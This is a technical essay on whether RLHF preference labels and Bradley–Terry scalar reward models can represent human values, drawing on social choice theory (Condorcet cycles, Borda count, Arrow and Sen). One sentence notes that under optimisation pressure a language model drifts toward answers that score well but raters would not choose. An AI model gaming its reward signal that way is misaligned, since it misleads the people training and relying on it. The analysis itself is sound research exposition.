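# Whether pairwise preference labels and scalar reward models can represent human values

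## How comparisons between answers become a single score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, such as chatbots, on people's judgements of the systems' output. Developers use it for goals that nobody has managed to write as a formula, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone. Usually, a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A separate model, called the reward model, learns from many thousands of these choices to give any answer a score. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores.

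The single score is called a scalar reward. Whether it can represent what people value depends on three questions: whether a recorded choice reflects a settled preference, whether one score can capture all of one person's preferences, and whether one score can capture the preferences of many people who disagree. A favorable answer to one question is not evidence about the others, and each question arises at a different step in the procedure.

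### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The procedure took its modern form in work that did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the tasks' own scores. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that better fitted a goal described in a sentence or two. They could also call the clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers then left out the pair. A typical comparison took three to five seconds.

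Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, sets out the version for language models:

1. Developers take a language model that already follows instructions, give it a prompt and sample two answers.
2. A rater (a person who gives such judgements) reads both and records which is better. That record is a preference label.
3. Developers train a reward model on the labels. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into one number.
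4. The original language model answers further prompts, the reward model scores each whole answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI used the method it later followed for ChatGPT. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into all its pairs, so nine answers gave 36 comparisons. OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000 in the last stage of training.

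The last step has a brake built into it. Developers look for the model $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is an answer that $\pi$ produces, $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the reward model's score and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and answers. The second term measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model at the start of this stage, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Developers need the brake because the score is only a proxy: under enough pressure a language model drifts towards answers that score well and that raters would not choose.

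Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the labels, most often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO is derived from the same formula for choices, so it relies on the same assumptions about raters.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

That formula is older than computing. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo, who called its parameters "playing strengths"; Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave it its standard form in 1952. The Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same idea. Applied to two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, it reads

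$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ is the probability that a rater prefers the first answer to the second, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, turns any number into a probability.

If the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, the difference is 1, and the predicted chance that the first answer wins is $\sigma(1)$, or about 73%. Adding 5 to both scores gives 6 and 5, which leaves the difference and the prediction unchanged. The predicted chance is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the first answer scores 2 higher.

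So only score differences between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about poetry and subtracting 20 from the score of every answer about tax would not change any predictions. A real reward model will assign some overall level to each prompt's answers, but the labels do not determine that level, so a poem that scores 6 is not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 5. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues shifted their scores to an average of zero.

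To fit the scores, developers minimise a loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c)-r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

$D$ is the collection of labels, $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the answers the rater chose and rejected, and $\theta$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. The average now runs over the labels. If the first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0, a label favouring the first adds a loss of 0.31 and a label favouring the second adds 1.31. If 73 of 100 labels on this pair favour the first answer, the average loss is lowest when its score is almost exactly 1 higher than the second's, so the gap between two scores expresses a win rate on another scale.

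Unanimous labels are a problem because the loss keeps falling however large the gap between the two scores becomes. Christiano and colleagues dealt with a related problem by assuming that one label in ten was random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the choice is. With that correction, the model predicts that an answer scoring 1 will beat an answer scoring 0 in 71% of comparisons, and it never predicts a win rate above 95%, however large the gap.

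The 73% could come from one rater who wavers and chooses the first answer 73 times out of 100, or from 100 raters, of whom 73 firmly prefer the first answer and 27 just as firmly prefer the second. The standard reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who chose, so both cases produce the same score. Anything that affects a label but is not given to the reward model is called hidden context.

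The formula also ties comparisons to one another. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula implies that A beats C 88% of the time, regardless of how often raters actually prefer A to C. Fang and colleagues note that $n$ items have $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities, which the Bradley–Terry model describes with only $n-1$ free numbers. For ten answers, that is 45 probabilities from nine numbers. Having so few free numbers makes it possible to learn from sparse data, but it also means the model can't fit preferences that don't follow this pattern.

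### What the score takes for granted

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, wrote out premises that RLHF inherits from philosophy, economics and control theory, among them that preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher measured reward means better behaviour. For a reward model that learns from many raters, it is useful to split these more finely. Reading its score as a measure of human values takes six assumptions:

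- The rater has a preference. Some interfaces offer no tie, and a rater with no view still has to produce a label.
- The label records that preference. Haste, a misreading or the layout of the screen can come between the two.
- The preference is transitive: a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. No set of scores can reproduce choices that go round in a circle, as in rock–paper–scissors, and majorities can form such circles (Condorcet cycles) even when no individual does. When developers split one rater's ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did, the pairs cannot contain a circle, so data of that kind cannot reveal whether the assumption holds.
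- One number suffices. An answer can be kinder and less accurate than its rival, and the score has to settle the exchange rate.
- Raters can be pooled. The loss treats all the labels as if a single person had given them.
- Preferences stand for values, which a number of philosophers deny.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if a person's preferences satisfy four axioms, a single utility function can represent them, and the person's choices amount to maximising its expected value. The axioms are completeness (any two options can be compared), transitivity (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), continuity (no option is infinitely better than another) and independence (mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better). Lambert argues in *Lecture 8* of his course that essentially none of this holds in RLHF, because preferences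 drift during labelling, depend on framing and have many dimensions. He is probably right that the axioms do not strictly hold, but this does not establish how often raters violate them or by how much. In his textbook, he calls the Bradley–Terry form a useful approximation that often works well.

### Why comparisons displaced ratings

A developer could instead ask raters to score each answer out of five. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons over absolute scores because they found comparisons easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning. Scoring also requires each rater to apply the same standard to every answer, and different raters to share that standard, whereas comparing requires them only to judge the two answers on the screen. When OpenAI researchers applied the method to language in 2019, they asked raters to choose the best of four texts. Work on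 summarisation in 2020 switched to pairs, which became the norm.

A preference label doesn't show whether either answer is good. Both may be wrong, with the chosen one only less so. Developers often collect some information about how strongly raters prefer one answer. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with no midpoint. But developers, including Anthropic, usually reduce these ratings to chosen and rejected before training. Meta tried to keep this information in Llama 2 by requiring a larger gap in scores where raters saw a larger gap in quality, then dropped the extra term in the training loss for Llama 3 after the benefit shrank with scale. Training therefore normally uses ordinal information (which answer is better) but not cardinal information (by how much).

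### Where preference reward models are still in use

In 2022 RLHF was the main step in turning a text predictor into an assistant, but by 2026 it is one of several. Developers now reward correctness directly, without a rater, on tasks where software can check the result, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code with tests. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, got most of its reinforcement learning this way, but its final stage also used preference reward models for general requests. Developers commonly combine the two, using automatic checks where there is a right answer and preferences for tone, style, helpfulness and other matters of judgement.

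The rater is often another AI model. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model compares two answers against written principles and picks the one that fits them better. A reward model then learns from those picks as usual. NVIDIA mixes human and AI labels in training its Nemotron models. The leading closed laboratories do not disclose how they divide the work, but Lambert, a well-placed insider, has the impression that they still regard human preference data as a competitive advantage.

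Rubrics are the newest substitute. A rubric is a checklist for one prompt ("includes exactly five artifacts", "explains the origin of each"), and a judge model marks the answer against it. Rubrics sometimes avoid the need for preference labels, but several 2026 methods build the checklist from them. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts from pairs that raters have judged, generates five candidate rubrics for each pair, and checks whether each rubric supports the rater's choice. A judge model then uses the resulting rubrics to compare new outputs, and the winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports and rewards it when the rubric favours the report that people preferred. With that reward alone, the rubrics matched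 the human choice on about 65% of held-out pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a quality score from an AI judge and a format check raised accuracy slightly, but the human preference reward remained the main signal.

These replacements remove different assumptions. A checked reward removes the rater. Labels from an AI model change the rater but keep the same formula, loss and single score. A rubric makes the criteria visible, but training still has to combine its verdicts into one number.

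### What "faithfully represent" could mean

People who argue about whether a reward model represents preferences often have different standards in mind. The least demanding standard is that the answer the rater prefers gets the higher score. The size of the gap doesn't matter, so scores of 1 and 0 do as well as scores of 100 and 0. Christiano and colleagues used this standard when they defined preferences as "generated by" a reward function if the clip with the higher total reward is always preferred.

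Under a stricter standard, the scores must also reproduce the win rates, so a 73% preference gets a gap of 1 and a 95% preference gets a gap of about 3. The size of the gap matters in training. With $\beta$ set to 1, the language model that maximises the objective above multiplies its original odds of giving the first answer over the second by 2.7 when the gap is 1, and by about 20 when the gap is 3. Training with two reward models that rank all answers in the same order can therefore produce chatbots that behave quite differently.

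The difference between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people choose one over the other, which need not match how much the choice matters. Suppose that 99% of raters prefer the version of an answer without a spelling mistake, while raters split 60 to 40 over which of two answers gives safer medical advice. Scores fitted to those labels differ by 4.6 for the spelling mistake and by 0.4 for the medical advice.

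Finally, one might want the verdict a rater would reach after checking the facts and taking time to reconsider. The loss does not include that verdict, so a reward model will match it only to the extent that raters would stand by the judgements they actually gave, sometimes within seconds.

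## Mathematical results on when a single score can fit the comparisons

With many raters, the least demanding standard is that scores reproduce the majority ordering, meaning that the answer most raters prefer in each pair gets the higher score. The stricter standard is that scores also reproduce the pooled win rate, which is the share of all raters' comparisons of a pair in which one answer wins. For some sets of comparisons, scores can reproduce the majority ordering but not the win rates.

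### Reproducing the majority ordering

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows when scores can match majority preferences in a finite set of answers where no pair splits the raters evenly. Scores can rank the majority's choice higher in every pair if and only if the set contains no Condorcet cycle, which is a chain of answers in which each beats the next by a majority and the last beats the first.

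No set of scores can fit comparisons that contain a cycle. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, then A would have to score higher than itself. If there is no cycle, the answers can be ranked so that each beats all those below it, and any scores that decrease down the ranking will fit the comparisons.

Checking the answers three at a time is enough, because every longer cycle includes three answers that form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If D beats B, then B, C and D form a cycle. If B beats D, then A, B and D form a cycle.

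The theorem applies regardless of how the reward model computes its scores, so a larger network or a different formula still can't fit a cycle. Pooling can create a cycle even when each rater's preferences are consistent. In Condorcet's classic example, a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Whether individuals also have cyclic preferences is an empirical question.

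Few mixes of raters produce a cycle like the one in Condorcet's example. Liu and colleagues randomly sampled the shares of raters who held each of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of the resulting mixes produced a cycle.

### Reproducing the win rates

The condition for win rates is stricter. Under Bradley–Terry, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds of the first answer winning, which is the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Score differences add up along a chain, so the log-odds must too:

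$$\log\frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}} = \log\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{1-p_{BC}}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons in which A beats B.

Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. There is no cycle, and scores of 3, 2 and 1 reproduce the majority ordering. But a 60% win rate means odds of 1.5 to 1, and two such steps give odds of 2.25 to 1, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts win rates of 68%, 68% and 82%, which preserve the order but don't match any of the actual rates.

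These numbers are plausible. Suppose C is a copy of A with a mistake in it, while B takes a different approach to the question. Nearly everyone prefers A to C, but people disagree about how B compares with them. Ten raters with fixed rankings can produce these figures: four rank the answers A, C, B; three rank them B, A, C; two A, B, C; and one B, C, A.

A curve other than the logistic function could fit this example, since it would only need to turn a one-step gap into 60% and a two-step gap into 90%. Some other patterns don't fit any such curve. Fang and colleagues describe strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C more than half the time, A's win rate against C is at least the higher of those two rates. All models in which the win rate rises with the score difference have this property. If A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and A beats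 C only 55% of the time, scores can still put the three in order, but no such model can give the right percentages.

The additivity condition also means that a small error about a pair on which almost everyone agrees can greatly change the prediction for a pair that nobody has compared. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2025) considers a case in which A beats C 99% of the time and C beats B 2% of the time. If one training run learns 98.01% for A against C and another learns 99.99%, the predicted chance that A beats B is 50% in the first run and 99.5% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the second run, which doesn't match its own formula.)

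### What training does with a cycle

In Condorcet's example, each answer in the cycle beats the next one in two-thirds of comparisons, or odds of 2 to 1. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use these win rates to show why a single score cannot fit the comparisons. The log-odds around the cycle sum to $3\log 2$, or about 2.08, but the score differences must sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once.

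If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. In a Bradley–Terry model, the best-fitting scores always predict the same number of wins for each answer as it actually had. Here every answer wins half of its comparisons, and equal scores match this by predicting 50% for every pair.

The model's loss is 0.6931 nats per comparison, only about 0.057 more than the 0.6365 for a predictor using the true win rates. A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural. However, the scores keep none of the information in the labels about these three answers. Reinforcement learning on the equal scores would leave the language model's original odds of producing A, B or C unchanged.

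### Whether cycles are likely among real answers

Liu and colleagues also prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. They assume that at least three raters each rank all $n$ answers without ties, and that the rankings are drawn independently at random. In the simplest version, called impartial culture, all rankings are equally likely. The chance of at least one cycle is then at least $1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$.

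With three raters, any three given answers form a cycle with probability 1/18. If we divide $n$ answers into separate groups of three, the chance that no group forms a cycle is $(17/18)^{\lfloor n/3\rfloor}$, where $\lfloor n/3\rfloor$ is the number of complete groups. So the chance of a cycle is at least 16% with nine answers, 85% with 100 and 99.7% with 300. The true figures are higher because answers from different groups can also form cycles.

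Under impartial culture, no answer is favoured over any other, which Liu and colleagues concede can be unrealistic. They therefore extend the result to the Luce model, which gives each answer a positive weight. A rater picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks the next from the remaining answers in the same way until all are ranked. As long as the weights stay within a fixed range, cycles still become nearly certain as $n$ grows.

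The constants now depend on that range and on the number of raters, and they can be tiny. Suppose there are three raters and the best answer has twice the weight of the worst, so that it wins 67% of comparisons between them. The explicit bound in the proof then guarantees an even chance of a cycle only once there are about 29,000 answers. If the best answer beats the worst 90% of the time, the bound requires about 240 million. The argument behind the bound is loose, so cycles may well appear with far fewer answers, but the theorem gives little reason to expect them among the two to nine that a rater typically sees. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually rank only a few answers. They let $n$ go to infinity because a language model can produce any number of answers, but most of those would be gibberish, and including them would greatly widen the range of weights.

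A more basic difficulty in applying the Luce result to reward models is that the theorem's cycles come from using a small panel of raters. As Fang and colleagues note, the Bradley–Terry model can be derived from rankings of this kind. For example, an answer with weight 2 beats an answer with weight 1 two times in three, as the formula requires. Majorities across the whole population therefore never cycle, and a perfect set of scores exists. With three raters and thousands of answers of similar quality, however, some majorities will prefer the lower-weight answer by chance. If developers kept the answers fixed and added raters, the cycles would disappear, provided that the weights differ. Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe the theorem as a result about a growing pool of raters, when it is about a growing number of answers.

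Real disagreement is also more organised than independent draws from one set of weights. Suppose an odd number of raters differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers whichever answer is closer to their ideal length. The rater with the middle ideal is then on the winning side of every comparison, so majorities follow that person's ranking and can't cycle. When raters differ in several ways at once, cycles can arise that persist however many raters are added, as with Condorcet's three groups. Liu and colleagues prove that cycles are possible and, under their assumptions, eventually unavoidable. They cite a documented cycle in a large electorate, but their own experiments are simulations from the Luce model, which don't measure how common cycles are among the answers that chatbots actually give.

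### What the representation blurs and what no score can fit

So far each answer has had its own freely chosen score. A real reward model computes each score from its internal state, a list of numbers called a representation, so two answers with the same representation must get the same score.

Dong and colleagues use this fact to split a reward model's excess loss, which is its loss minus that of a predictor that knows every pooled win rate:

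$$\mathcal{L}(r)-\mathcal{L}^* = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p\,\|\,\tilde p)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r))\right]$$

Here $\bar p$ is the pooled win rate for a pair of answers, $\tilde p$ is the average win rate over all pairs that the reward model cannot distinguish from that pair, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the win rate that the scores predict. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the extra loss from predicting one probability when another is true. The first term, the embedding loss, is the extra loss from treating different answers as the same. The second term, the agreement cost, is the loss that no score can remove when the scores are the best possible.

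Their example applies this to the two-in-three cycle. Each answer has two yes-or-no features: A has only the first, B has only the second, and C has both. A reward model that uses only the first feature must give A and C the same score. B loses to A two times in three and beats C two times in three, so its average win rate against them is 50%. Equal scores for all three answers fit that average exactly, so the whole 0.057 is embedding loss. Adding the second feature makes the three answers distinct, which reduces the embedding loss to zero and turns the 0.057 into agreement cost.

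More generally, Dong and colleagues prove that when a representation gains detail without losing any, the average squared error from blurring cannot rise and a lower bound on the agreement cost cannot fall. They conclude that a representation can be too rich as well as too poor, but that doesn't follow from the split alone. A reward model can compute any score from the finer representation that it could compute from the coarser one, so the lowest achievable total cannot rise. If the total does rise, the cause must be something else, such as limited data, incomplete fitting, or the cap on score gaps that their theorems impose.

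They tested the idea on synthetic data and on three real datasets: joke ratings (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi) and human judgements of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). For the real data, they represented each joke, type of sushi or chatbot response with a pretrained sentence encoder and varied the number of dimensions. They report that, across these settings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

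A single score can fail to fit the win rates exactly even when majority preferences contain no cycle. In the example with win rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, the log-odds from A to B to C and back to A sum to −1.39 instead of zero, and the best-fitting scores add about 0.018 nats of log loss per pair. That is nearly a third of the added loss in the two-in-three cycle. The results for jokes and sushi suggest that pooled win rates depart from Bradley–Terry in ordinary matters of taste, but they don't show whether majority preferences form cycles. Among the datasets, only MT-Bench contains the kind of text that reward models score.

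### What Bradley–Terry training recovers when its assumption is false

Training produces scores whether or not the true win rates fit the Bradley–Terry formula. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, 2026) prove that, given enough data, training finds the closest win rates that do fit it. "Closest" means the lowest average $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ from the true win rates, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

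That weighting can change which option ranks first. In the two-in-three cycle, if nobody compares C with A, the model fits the remaining pairs perfectly by ranking A above B and B above C. It then predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, when in fact C beats A 67% of the time. If the missing comparison is A against B, B ranks first, and if it is B against C, C ranks first. The raters are the same in each case, so the developer's choice of which pairs to show them determines the winner.

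Pukdee and colleagues checked their theorem on synthetic data with 16 items. They built one table of win rates that obeyed Bradley–Terry and another that violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores moved towards the same target for both tables. The average error in the predicted win rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the table that obeyed Bradley–Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points for the other. More labels of the same kind make the scores more precise, but they can't remove the error that comes from assuming Bradley–Terry when it doesn't hold.

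The Bradley–Terry formula is guaranteed to fit exactly if the process that generates the data draws the chosen and rejected answers independently of each other for each prompt. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of appearing as the chosen answer and its probability of appearing as the rejected one. Pukdee and colleagues suggest using independence as a check on datasets. If someone made each chosen answer by editing the rejected one, for example, the two are not independent, and the formula may be wrong for that data. Failing the check is only a warning sign, because the win rates can still fit the formula.

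They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public preference datasets and tested all of them on one of the datasets, UltraFeedback. Accuracy ranged from 74% for a model trained on HH-RLHF, which emphasises safety, to 82% for one trained on UltraFeedback. This fits the view that the choice of comparisons in a dataset matters. But another reward model supplied the test labels, and labels that follow a single score cannot contain a cycle. The test therefore cannot measure how often no single score fits the preferences of human majorities.

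### Being wrong about some pairs and still choosing well

A reward model can misjudge many pairs and still be useful if the answers it ranks highest are good. Pukdee and colleagues give a condition for ordering two answers correctly. If a true score exists, the learned scores keep the answers in the right order whenever the error in the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. A pair that raters split 88 to 12 has a true gap of about 2, so any smaller error leaves the order correct. A pair they split 52 to 48 is easy to reverse, but almost half of the raters prefer the reversed order.

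Scores can also put the majority's preferred answer first when other answers form a cycle. Liu and colleagues show that answers always sort into tiers if no pair is tied. Each tier is a single answer or a group that forms a cycle, and every answer in a higher tier beats every answer in a lower one. In one of their examples, A beats B 51% of the time, B beats C 51% of the time and C beats A 54% of the time, but a fourth answer, D, beats each of them between 51% and 53% of the time. No scores can reproduce all these majorities, but Bradley–Terry training on the same number of comparisons for each pair still puts D first because D has the highest average win rate.

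Training can also go wrong when there is no cycle. In another of their examples, two raters rank three answers A, B, C and three raters rank them C, A, B. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, and the majority ordering is C, A, B. Yet A has the highest average win rate, since all five raters prefer it to B, so training on every rater's view of every pair gives A the top score. The fitted model predicts that A beats C 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Ranking by average win rate is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which can place another answer above the majority's favourite. Liu and colleagues see such cases as a reason to prefer Nash learning, which uses predicted win rates instead of scores.

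Dong and colleagues cite a more favorable 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues, who found that if only one rater labels each pair, RLHF follows pairwise majorities and chooses an answer that beats all the others. Developers often collect data in roughly this way. But the condition also weakens the guarantee, because when raters split 60 to 40, a single label has a 40% chance of reflecting the minority view.

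In the five-rater example, the score appears to fail because it ranks A above C, the majority's favourite. But two raters rank C last and nobody ranks A last, so it isn't obvious that training chose the worse answer.

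## Mathematical results on pooling raters who disagree

In the five-rater example, Bradley–Terry training gave the top score to the answer with the highest average win rate, although most raters preferred another answer to it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in general, training gives the top score to the answer with the highest average win rate when the labels depend on hidden context, such as which rater gave them.

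### Hidden context and the Borda theorem

The paper's main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Suppose 80% of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The labels don't record income, so the reward model learns a single low score for answers that mention the grant, and applies it even to students who need the money.

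Hidden context includes more than a rater's identity. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from raters who chose the more helpful answer with labels from raters who chose the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both sets has no input showing which question a rater was answering. A lapse of attention is also hidden context, since it can change the label but is not recorded in the data.

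Siththaranjan and colleagues write $u(a,z)$ for the value of answer $a$ in hidden context $z$. The pooled win rate of $a$ against $b$ is then

$$p(a,b) = \Pr_z\left[u(a,z) > u(b,z)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr_z\left[u(a,z) = u(b,z)\right]$$

where $\Pr_z$ is the probability over contexts, so a tie counts as half a win. Only the order of the two values matters here, not the distance between them.

The theorem is that Bradley–Terry training gives $a$ a higher score than $b$ exactly when $a$ has the higher Borda count, meaning the higher average win rate against the other answers. The proof starts from the fact that the best-fitting scores predict the right total number of wins for each answer. If $r(a)$ is the score of $a$, then for every answer

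$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a}p(a,c)$$

Suppose $a$ scores higher than $b$. The model predicts that $a$ does better than $b$ against every other answer and beats $b$ in more than half of their comparisons. So $a$ has the higher predicted total, and because predicted and actual totals match, it also has the higher actual total. Answers with equal scores have equal totals, so ordering by score always agrees with ordering by total.

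The proof needs three conditions. There must be unlimited data, so that the labels show the true win rates. Every pair must appear equally often. And each answer must have its own freely chosen score, whatever the scores of similar answers. (Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when raters are unanimous.)

Real data violate the second condition because developers usually sample answers from a language model, which produces some answers far more often than others. But if the two answers in each pair are sampled independently, the same proof works with a weighted average. Each answer's rank then depends on how often it beats answers sampled from the model.

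### How the ranking depends on the other answers

If we relabel the five-rater example so that A is the majority's favourite, 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% to 40%, and B beats C every time. But B's average win rate is 0.7, against 0.6 for A and 0.2 for C, so B gets the top score.

If the developer leaves C out, A beats B 60% to 40% and gets the top score, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Including C helps B because every rater prefers B to C, while 40% prefer C to A.

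A different extra answer has the opposite effect. Let D be a slightly worse version of A, which every rater places directly below A. The average win rates are then as follows:

| Answers compared | A | B | C | D | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.60 | 0.40 | | | A |
| A, B, C | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.20 | | B |
| A, B, D | 0.80 | 0.40 | | 0.30 | A |
| A, B, C, D | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.40 | A |

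The case for B depends on C, which was in the comparison only because the language model happened to produce it. No rater ranks B last among A, B and C. Another possible argument for B is that raters who put C between B and A probably feel more strongly about the choice between A and B than raters who put nothing between them. If the model had produced D instead of C, the same reasoning would have favoured A. In this way, a language model that writes many poor answers in one style will raise the scores of its good answers in that style.

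### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Other ways of combining rankings have problems too. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that if there are at least three options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective ranking can meet all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Unanimity, also called Pareto optimality: if everyone ranks A above B, so does the collective ranking.
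- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- Transitivity: if the collective ranking puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- No dictator: there is no individual whose strict preferences always prevail.

The Borda count violates independence, as C and D showed. Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence but violates transitivity, because majorities can form Condorcet cycles. So replacing Bradley–Terry training with another rule for combining rankings would only change which condition fails.

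Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, draws the much stronger conclusion that no unique voting rule can align AI systems democratically, and that aligning a system with everyone's values through RLHF is impossible. Arrow's theorem doesn't establish this, because it shows only that every rule breaks a condition for some combination of rankings, which may not be the one a developer faces. For example, when raters differ only in how long they like answers to be, and their number is odd, a majority vote on each pair satisfies the other four conditions. The theorem also covers only rules that take rankings as input, so it applies to standard preference labels but not to measurements of how much people care. Mishra's proposal that developers publish the voting rule they use doesn't depend on the stronger conclusion.

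He also applies a theorem by Amartya Sen, which concerns private matters that each person should decide alone. Sen proved that no rule can work for all preferences, respect unanimity and give each of two people the final say over at least one pair of options. In Mishra's example, a chatbot can say that a political party is fascist, say that it is not, or stay neutral. One rater ranks these neutral, fascist, not fascist, and another ranks them not fascist, neutral, fascist. Suppose the first rater decides between "fascist" and "not fascist" and the second decides between "not fascist" and "neutral". "Fascist" then beats "not fascist", which beats "neutral", which beats "fascist" because both raters prefer it. (Mishra lets the second rater decide both of the pairs he discusses, which gives a consistent ranking and no conflict.)

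Sen's result matters most when everyone has to receive the same answer. If the two raters care only about their own answers, a developer can avoid the conflict by giving each a different answer. Mishra recommends building systems for particular groups of users.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) also describes how RLHF differs from an election. In standard voting theory, a fixed set of voters each rank a fixed list of candidates, and a rule picks a winner. In RLHF, each rater sees a small sample from an endless set of answers, the raters may not represent the users, and the reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared. Some of the standard conditions on voting rules therefore need restating. The paper's version of unanimity applies to unseen answers and includes a margin. If every rater in the population values one answer more than another by over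 a set amount, the first answer's score must exceed the second's by more than that amount.

They warn against taking Arrow's theorem to mean that public input into AI systems cannot work, since different decisions call for different conditions. They add that Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, also in 2024, recommend using voting theory for RLHF, with more emphasis on conditions about how voters behave. I agree with the warning, but a failure of independence worries me more for a reward model than for an election, because the training data contain whatever answers the developer happened to sample instead of an official list of candidates.

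### Training with one label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that RLHF follows majorities when exactly one rater labels each pair in a finite set of answers. Different raters may label different pairs, and the labels may form a cycle. They offer this result as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice.

Training follows the labels because each win rate is now either 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda count depends only on how many other answers it beats. In a set of ten, an answer that beats all the others has nine wins, and the rest have at most eight.

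Because a single label can reflect the minority view, the population's favourite may still lose. In the example with A, B and C, suppose a separate randomly chosen rater labels each pair. B always beats C, while A has a 60% chance of beating B and an independent 60% chance of beating C. A beats both rivals 36% of the time, B beats both 40% of the time, and in the remaining 24% the labels form a cycle and all three scores are equal. So B still comes first more often than A, although 60% of raters rank A first. If one randomly chosen rater labels all three pairs, as when OpenAI's raters ranked several answers to a prompt, A comes first 60% of the time.

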